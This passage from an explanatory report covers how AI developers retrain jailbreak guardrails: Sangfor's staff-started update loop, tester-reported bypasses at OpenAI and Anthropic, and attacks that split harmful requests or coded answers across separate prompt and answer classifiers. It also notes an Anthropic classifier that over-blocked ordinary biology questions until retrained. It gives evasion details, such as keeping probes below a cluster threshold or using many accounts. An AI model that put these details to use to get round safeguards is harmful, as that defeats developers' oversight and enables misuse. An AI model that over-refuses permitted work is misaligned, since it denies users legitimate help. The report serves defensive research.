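On the two kinds of misinformation, AdaptiveGuard's alarm never went off and the guardrail never adapted. On the other four threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still let it train on all the examples from those four threats, so the table makes its alarm look better than it was.

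The comparison also favours Sangfor, which drew the test prompts from its own traffic and labelled them by its own rules. Another company's guardrail may score badly because it follows a different policy on, for example, whether a chatbot may discuss a territorial dispute. If a government starts to regulate a topic, the same prompts suddenly get a new label, and no detector can learn that from the prompts alone.

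### Humans at the start of the loop

Sangfor therefore relies on its security staff to start each update. They look for new jailbreaks in customers' complaints, their own tests, research papers and forums. To find new harmful topics, they also use an automatic signal, which measures each conversation's average distance from the ten most similar ones in the training data. Staff examine conversations whose distance exceeds a threshold that 1% of the training conversations exceed, but only when at least 30 of them form a cluster. This spares staff from reviewing isolated oddities, but an attacker who sends 20 similar prompts stays below the limit.

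Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. The harmless examples matter most for new topics. If every gambling prompt in the training data were harmful, the guardrail would learn to block the whole subject, so the system adds harmless prompts such as requests for help quitting.

The current guardrail then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. For the gambling threat, this selection gave an f-measure of 98.6 with 2,740 examples, compared with 97.3 with all 4,000 and 90.1 with the difficult ones alone. The system then trains a new guardrail from the original base model on all the examples kept so far, which limits forgetting. It installs the new guardrail if the f-measure is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more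 than five points on any old one.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in that language. Staff then took over. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the training data harder to poison.

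### What developers do when someone reports a bypass

The large developers' own accounts describe updates that begin with reports from outside testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the two teams met about once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain a classifier, while others exposed mistakes in the product's configuration that retraining would not have fixed.

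By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while developing an attack. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but expects that an ordinary user with so many flags would lose access. The Louisville simulations don't include this defence, so the attacker can probe thousands of times without consequences. The defence depends on the company linking the probes to one person, so an attacker with many accounts could weaken it.

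A report can also arrive after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity safeguards of a model released on June 9. The US government imposed export controls three days later, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users until July 1. Meanwhile, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique, which would be more informative because variants were much harder to block in Peng and colleagues' tests.

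Retraining can also correct excessive caution. Anthropic released the same model with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests.

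*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how written rules about allowed and forbidden content can guide the generation of training data. When the rules change, the developer can generate the examples again, which is easier than adapting a stock of old labels. But the developer cannot tell from the rules which new disguises attackers will use.

### When two classifiers leave a gap between them

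Anthropic's classifiers also show a risk of dividing information between two models. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another that saw only the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found an attack so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one weakness.

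*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the division between the classifier that reads the prompt and the one that reads the answer. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking prompt. Others got the chatbot to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the prompt. Each half of the conversation could look harmless on its own. Predict-Detect's split has the same weakness when an attack is unusual only in its combination of visible and hidden features.

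Such disguises give the attacker worse answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage, so they replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few cases, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the systems were equally strong.

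The later version adds a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Probes made different errors from the text classifier, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. Probes also add almost no computation, because the chatbot has already computed the activations.

The probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a combination of the probe and a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the user. The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. With automated tools and a lot of effort, expert testers had found such methods against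 an earlier two-stage version without probes.

### How close these systems come to Predict-Detect

| System | Second signal | Does it directly affect what users see? | What starts retraining | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Detect | Model trained on other features | No | Disagreement, then a check with labels | Analysts |
| Piet and colleagues | The prompt's effect with other requests | No | Weekly schedule | People for the first month, then the classifier |
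| Peng and colleagues | Check of answers after delivery | No | An observed jailbreak | The check, then generated variants |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | Distance from familiar prompts, measured inside the guardrail | No | Each unfamiliar prompt | In effect, the alarm |
| Ming and colleagues | Distance from past conversations, and staff reports | No | Confirmation by staff | Staff, then language models |
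| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe inside the chatbot | Yes | Weaknesses found by testers | Written rules |

The feature split is the hardest part to transfer. An operator can divide 46 properties of a web page between two models, but half the words of a prompt often mean little without the other half. The natural way to split is by source of information, such as the text, the chatbot's activations and the prompt's effect when someone combines it with other requests. Each source can support a classifier that covers the whole conversation.

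The detecting classifier can be kept secret, but some attacks then get through before retraining can start. In the earlier phishing example, about 270 malicious pages did. A bank might accept that, but a developer worried about weapons can't accept 270 harmful answers. Peng and colleagues likewise say their own method suits misuse where each failure does little damage. Cunningham and colleagues' probe therefore blocks answers directly, which lets attackers test their prompts against it. Unlike Predict-Detect, though, their system has been tested by people trying to defeat all of it.

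Rare jailbreaks barely change the disagreement rate, so it is the wrong alarm for them. The monitor in JailbreaksOverTime avoids this problem by judging each prompt separately, but it needs a very low false-positive rate. If a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and 100 are jailbreaks, a monitor that wrongly reports 1% of harmless prompts sends analysts about 1,000 false reports a day, more than ten times what the average company cited earlier can label.

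Comparing the monitor with the classifier would still be useful, because the most valuable reports are about prompts that the classifier let through. Piet and colleagues tried treating every such report as correct, without human review. This raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the share of harmless prompts blocked from 1% to 1.1%. On a stream with one jailbreak per thousand prompts, that would mean about 1,000 more wrongly blocked prompts for every extra jailbreak caught, at least with attacks like those in their data. The number would be far lower with unfamiliar attacks, which the monitor caught several times as often as the classifier did.
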